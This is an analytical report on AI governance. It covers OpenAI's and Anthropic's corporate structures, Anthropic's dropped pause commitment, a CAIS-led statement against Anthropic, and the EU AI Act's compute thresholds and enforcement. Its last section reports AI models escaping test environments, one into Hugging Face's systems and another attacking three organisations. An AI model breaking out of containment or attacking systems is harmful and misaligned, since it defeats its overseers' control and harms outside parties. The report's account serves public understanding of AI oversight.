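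The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, so it can still dismiss a chief executive through them. Conditions agreed with Delaware's attorney general require those directors to consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. But the two boards consist largely of the same people, so the nonprofit would be using its power against a company run by its own board members. Altman sits on both boards, and ABC7 News reported in May 2026 that Taylor chaired both.

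### Defensive technology and a "light-touch" bill

The first item in issue 27 was an essay by Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. He was responding to effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. Buterin shares its optimism about most technology but considers AI a threat to humanity's existence. He is also wary of handing control to governments, because Stalin and Mao caused some of history's worst catastrophes, and AI could help rulers like them watch and control whole populations.

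He proposed "d/acc" instead, which would speed up technologies that protect people without concentrating power. The "d" stands for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential development. The Center for AI Safety listed cleaner indoor air and faster vaccines against pandemics, and software that developers can prove is secure. It also listed infrastructure that would keep food and energy flowing after a nuclear war, when broken supply chains would cause most of the deaths. Buterin suggested prediction markets and Community Notes for finding the truth amid AI persuasion. Community Notes lets users of Musk's social network X add corrections to posts.

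CAIS praised the essay and raised no objections, although there is a fairly obvious one. Better air filters help against someone who uses AI to make a virus, but they don't stop a company from training a model it cannot control. Buterin later moved towards accepting this. In a January 2025 follow-up, he discussed a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two in an emergency. That would take a good deal of central control, which he wanted to divide among several international bodies.

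CAIS was more critical of the AI bill from Republican Senator John Thune and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar. Under the bill, developers of high-risk systems would certify their own compliance with Commerce Department standards and assess risks every two years. CAIS pointed out that the department would get no extra resources for enforcement. The department could fine a company for an accidental violation but could block a system only if the violation was intentional. The main provisions would also not cover many general-purpose models, including GPT-4, a gap that EU negotiators were then debating in their own law.

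These criticisms are sound, but CAIS did not distinguish between two of the bill's categories. It gave hiring and healthcare as examples of the high-risk uses, whereas developers of those "high-impact" systems would mainly have had to file transparency reports. Self-certification was for "critical-impact" systems, such as those running critical infrastructure. The Senate Commerce Committee approved an amended version in July 2024, but the full Senate never voted on it and the bill lapsed in January 2025.

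### Anthropic's trust and its promise to pause

Two months before the crisis, Anthropic had announced a plan for overseeing its own board. In issue 23, the Center for AI Safety reported that most of the board would become accountable to a Long-Term Benefit Trust of five people with no financial interest in the company. CAIS did not mention Anthropic's disclosure that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent.

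The trust was slow to gain a working majority on the board. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the trust could fill four of the seven seats in early October 2026, but one of those four was empty. Its appointees therefore made up half of the sitting directors, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The agreement governing the trust is still not public.

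Later that month Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust continues to elect a majority of the board. On most other matters, a special share held by a company the seven co-founders own carries 50.1% of the votes, enough to outvote all other shareholders. According to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), the share lapses once that company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. If most founders can't agree on a vote, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes.

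This protects Anthropic from impatient investors but does much less to constrain its founders. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic's staff have a class of shares with votes on certain matters, whereas OpenAI's staff won by threatening to leave. Mowshowitz also considers the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and its membership supports this view. In October 2026 the four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist.

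Anthropic also announced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under the policy, the company would test its models for dangerous capabilities, assign them risk levels, and strengthen its security and safeguards before training or releasing models at a higher level. The Center for AI Safety correctly noted that the policy was not a promise to avoid building dangerous models. It also warned that militaries might build such systems deliberately, whatever companies had promised. The Center did not spell out the policy's most demanding commitment, to pause if Anthropic's models advanced faster than its safety measures.

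Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said the company was shedding a "veneer of safety". She had thought the policy misguided from the start because it focused on future catastrophes and neglected harm that chatbots already cause. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says in its filing that it will host outside evaluators but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. This position has some merit, since a company that stops alone may hand the lead to less careful rivals, but the original promise had to hold despite that competition.

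### The statement of November 2026

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, CAIS and many public figures attacked the company in *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while racing to achieve it first. They also accused it of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, staff and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for regulation that suited it. They concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

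The signatories included the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, and Guillaume Verdon, the founder of the e/acc movement that Buterin had been responding to in 2023. Hiscott and Hendrycks counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The share sale went ahead and raised over $81 billion, a record.

CAIS was less open about its role on the day than in its newsletter. Its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), announces that CAIS had "joined" a coalition, although CAIS had organised the statement. Hendrycks had also advised xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, and one of xAI's co-founders signed the statement.

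The charges vary in strength. Anthropic did drop the commitments, as the record shows, but "quietly" is hard to defend because critics were discussing the change in the press at the time. Mowshowitz reads the company's own filing as making self-improvement its core business plan. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports a further allegation from CAIS that Anthropic had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. None of this shows that Anthropic is more dangerous than its rivals, which the statement concedes are in the same race. Some researchers do believe it is more dangerous. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that many he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

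An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants a "race to the top on safety", in which it pushes competitors to develop carefully by showing that this can succeed commercially. The spokesperson said the company remained true to that vision, but did not address the promise to pause.

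## 8 December 2023: the agreement on the EU AI Act

Three weeks before negotiators agreed on the EU AI Act, France, Germany and Italy, the EU's three largest economies, tried to take foundation models out of it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed the law in April 2021. By late 2023 the law was in final talks between the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The Center for AI Safety reported, in one item among the links in issue 26, that the three countries opposed any regulation of foundation models after lobbying by European AI companies, and that without a solution "the entire law may be in jeopardy".

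Parliament and Spain, which then chaired the Council, wanted stricter rules for the most powerful models. Under their plan, as described by Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholars, developers would red-team these models before release and outsiders would audit them afterwards. Parliament's negotiators walked out of a mid-November meeting in protest at the three countries' position, according to Silicon UK's *Sam Altman Ouster Adds Fuel To EU AI Regulation Debate*.

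The three governments circulated a joint paper on 18 November, the day after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. They proposed a code of conduct under which developers would publish data sheets about their models, with penalties only after repeated breaches. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* quotes them as arguing that the risks lie in the application of AI "rather than in the technology itself". Under their proposal, the law would have covered ChatGPT but not GPT-4, the model behind it.

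This argument has some merit, since the same model can be harmless in a game and dangerous in a hospital. But when a small company builds a hiring tool on someone else's model, only the model's developer can inspect the training data or fix the model's security. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, replied that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency and cybersecurity, which Parliament was already asking for.

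National industry probably mattered as much as principle. *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer, 2023) pointed to the German government's enthusiasm for the AI company Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former digital minister close to President Macron, led lobbying for the French company Mistral. Europe's creative industries lobbied on the other side because they wanted to know what developers had trained their models on.

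The OpenAI crisis gave supporters of binding rules a new argument. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, said it showed that "we cannot rely on voluntary agreements brokered by visionary leaders", according to Reuters' *Sam Altman’s ouster brings EU regulatory debates into the limelight* (2023). The Dutch digital minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, also cited it as a reason to regulate. The crisis probably changed no one's mind. Benifei was already defending rules for foundation models, and the three governments published their paper after Altman's dismissal.

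The Commission offered a compromise that dropped the term "foundation model" and required documentation and monitoring for powerful "general-purpose AI models". All sides were short of time because Parliament faced elections in June 2024. The final talks began on 6 December, and negotiators agreed on how to regulate the models within the first 22 hours. Agence Europe wrote that Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed".

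CAIS did not report the deal of 8 December in any issue of 2023. Its account came in issue 29, the following January.

### What the negotiators agreed

The Act regulates most AI according to its use. The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* (2023), a press release issued the day after the deal, lists the main banned uses. They include social scoring, manipulating people's behaviour, recognising emotions at work or in schools, collecting images of faces from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases, and some predictive policing of individuals.

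High-risk uses, such as assessing job applicants or setting credit scores, remain legal but are subject to requirements on data quality and documentation. Organisations that use such systems must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights. People can complain, and ask for an explanation of decisions that affect their rights. The main requirement for limited-risk systems is disclosure, such as telling users that AI generated a text or picture. The agreement adds no requirements for minimal-risk systems, which include most AI.

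A general-purpose model has no single use, so the negotiators wrote separate rules for it, in two tiers. Every developer must produce technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training material. The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk", which the deal linked to training compute above 10^25 operations. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a press release, their developers must also:

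- evaluate the models and test them adversarially;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- protect the models against cyberattacks;
- report serious incidents to the Commission;
- report on energy efficiency.

The Act exempts military and national security uses, systems used only for research and innovation, and people using AI privately. Police may use live facial recognition in public places for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim or preventing a terrorist attack, if a judge has authorised it.

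Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for banned uses, and €15 million or 3% for most other violations, whichever is higher. In both cases, the percentage gives the larger amount once turnover passes €500 million. Small companies have lower caps.

A new AI Office inside the Commission supervises general-purpose models, with advice from a panel of independent scientists. The AI Board, made up of representatives of the member states, coordinates enforcement and advises the Commission.

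### Mistakes in issue 29

Most of issue 29's account is accurate, but its second paragraph misstates the rules for general-purpose AI, which had nearly stopped the law. The Center for AI Safety wrote that the deal contained "risk assessment and mitigation requirements for all general purpose AI systems". The deal set two tiers, and developers in the lower one had only transparency duties, according to both the newsletter's own description just below and Parliament's press release.

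CAIS also wrote that Parliament and the Commission still had to vote on the deal, but the second vote was the Council's. The distinction mattered because the Council consists of national governments, and the three that had just opposed the rules for models could still have obstructed the deal. The member states' ambassadors approved the text unanimously on 2 February 2024.

According to issue 29, the bans applied to "private companies". They also apply to public authorities, which are the most likely users of predictive policing, and CAIS wrote later in the issue that the Act covers both. CAIS also reported an exemption for "educational and research use", but the Council's exemption is only for research and innovation. Education is one of the more tightly regulated areas, and CAIS's examples of high-risk systems include those that evaluate educational outcomes.

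CAIS also left out the limited-risk group, putting everything that was neither banned nor high-risk into the minimal-risk group. Its list of duties for the upper tier didn't mention reporting serious incidents.

The final law differs from CAIS's account on two points. Energy use became part of the technical documentation expected in both tiers. CAIS also wrote that member states would levy the fines, but the Commission itself fines developers of general-purpose models.

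### Comparing the two compute thresholds

A developer can estimate a model's training compute in advance by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by 6. For each token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more operations to work out how the parameter should change.

For a model with 500 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the result is 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 4.5 × 10^25. That is 4.5 times the EU threshold but less than half of the 10^26 threshold in Biden's order. The model would pass the EU threshold after about 3.3 trillion tokens, less than a quarter of the way through training, and would need about 33 trillion to reach the American one.

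This formula includes only the parameters that are active for each token. Many recent models use only a small part of the network for each token. If this one used 50 billion of its 500 billion parameters for each token, the total would be 4.5 × 10^24, below both thresholds.

In issue 29, CAIS counted two models above the EU threshold, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. Epoch AI has since identified 33, and the true number is almost certainly higher by now. The first model it estimated to be above 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Epoch AI projected from the trend that there would be about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by the research centre GovAI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028.

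These figures depend on estimates, because many developers don't publish their training compute. Where Epoch AI lacks details of a model's size, data or hardware, it estimates compute from benchmark scores. Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that public estimates had typically been too high, and that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 operations to train.

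There may be exceptions. In a discussion on LessWrong, one commenter thought that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, might well be above the threshold. backslashN (2026) began the discussion in *backslashN's Shortform*, noting that the figure includes the later stages of training and calling it bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. If developers can train frontier models with less computing power than expected, smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough.

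Biden's threshold would therefore have missed most of the year's models from a leading company. The EU's lower threshold has done better at covering powerful models, although Kaplan's statement doesn't rule out that some Claude models fall below it too. The lower threshold also covers many models that are no longer near the frontier.

### Is compute a good proxy for risk?

The argument for a compute threshold is mainly practical. Developers can check before training starts whether a model will cross the EU's threshold, as they can with Biden's. Large training runs are also expensive, so a high threshold spares small companies. The Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations" of capability, but says that a model's full abilities may become clearer only after release.

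The main objection to a fixed compute threshold is that training methods improve. GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10^25 operations to train. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year, a developer could match GPT-4 three years later with 2.5 × 10^24 operations, a quarter of the EU threshold. The threshold would exempt that model even though it covered an equally capable one three years earlier.

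The threshold can also be too strict by the law's own standard. The preamble defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A model trained with just over 10^25 floating-point operations fitted that description in 2023. Such a model probably no longer fits it, but the law still presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities.

The lawmakers anticipated both problems. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission's online copy of the provision, exceeding the threshold creates only a presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below it. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Annex XIII* (2024) lists what the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters and the quality or size of the training data. The Commission must also adjust the threshold when technical progress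 requires it. As of 27 July 2026, the threshold in the text was still 10^25.

Compute is therefore a reasonable first filter, provided the Commission uses its other powers. It would be hard to replace. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but noted drawbacks, including that loss doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn much of their skill at science and coding.

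### From agreement to enforcement

Parliament adopted the Act in March 2024 and the Council in May. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the bans applied from February 2025. The duties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, though developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help developers meet those duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. France, Germany and Italy had wanted a code instead of binding rules, but this code supplements the binding rules, so Meta has the same legal duties as the companies that signed.

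The rules for high-risk uses were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards and many of the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were late. Negotiators agreed on 6 May 2026 to delay the rules, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), and the European Parliament (2026) approved the delay on 16 June. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. The dates in the table come from the Act and from the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

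| Rules | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| Marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
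| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Issue 29 gave hiring and credit as its first examples of what the deal would regulate. Under the amendment, the main rules for them will start four years after the deal. The amendment also bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or produce child sexual abuse material. It gives the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising more of the systems that companies build on their own models.

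### The first cases

The Commission's powers over model developers took effect on 2 August 2026, and it soon had reason to use them. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

In October the Commission asked both companies for information, including whether the breaches had affected anyone in the EU. Euronews asked in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disputed the Act's reach.

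Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could begin that month or slip to January. A spokesperson would say only that the Commission had asked for information and was "currently assessing the replies", according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The companies could face fines of up to 3% of annual sales.

The legal difficulty is the research exemption, which issue 29 had presented as a way to encourage innovation. The final law excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both breaches happened during tests. But it also requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess dangers that may arise from development itself. Bloomberg's sources said the breaches could count as a failure of that risk assessment. The exemption would be harder to invoke if the companies were testing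 models they already sold.
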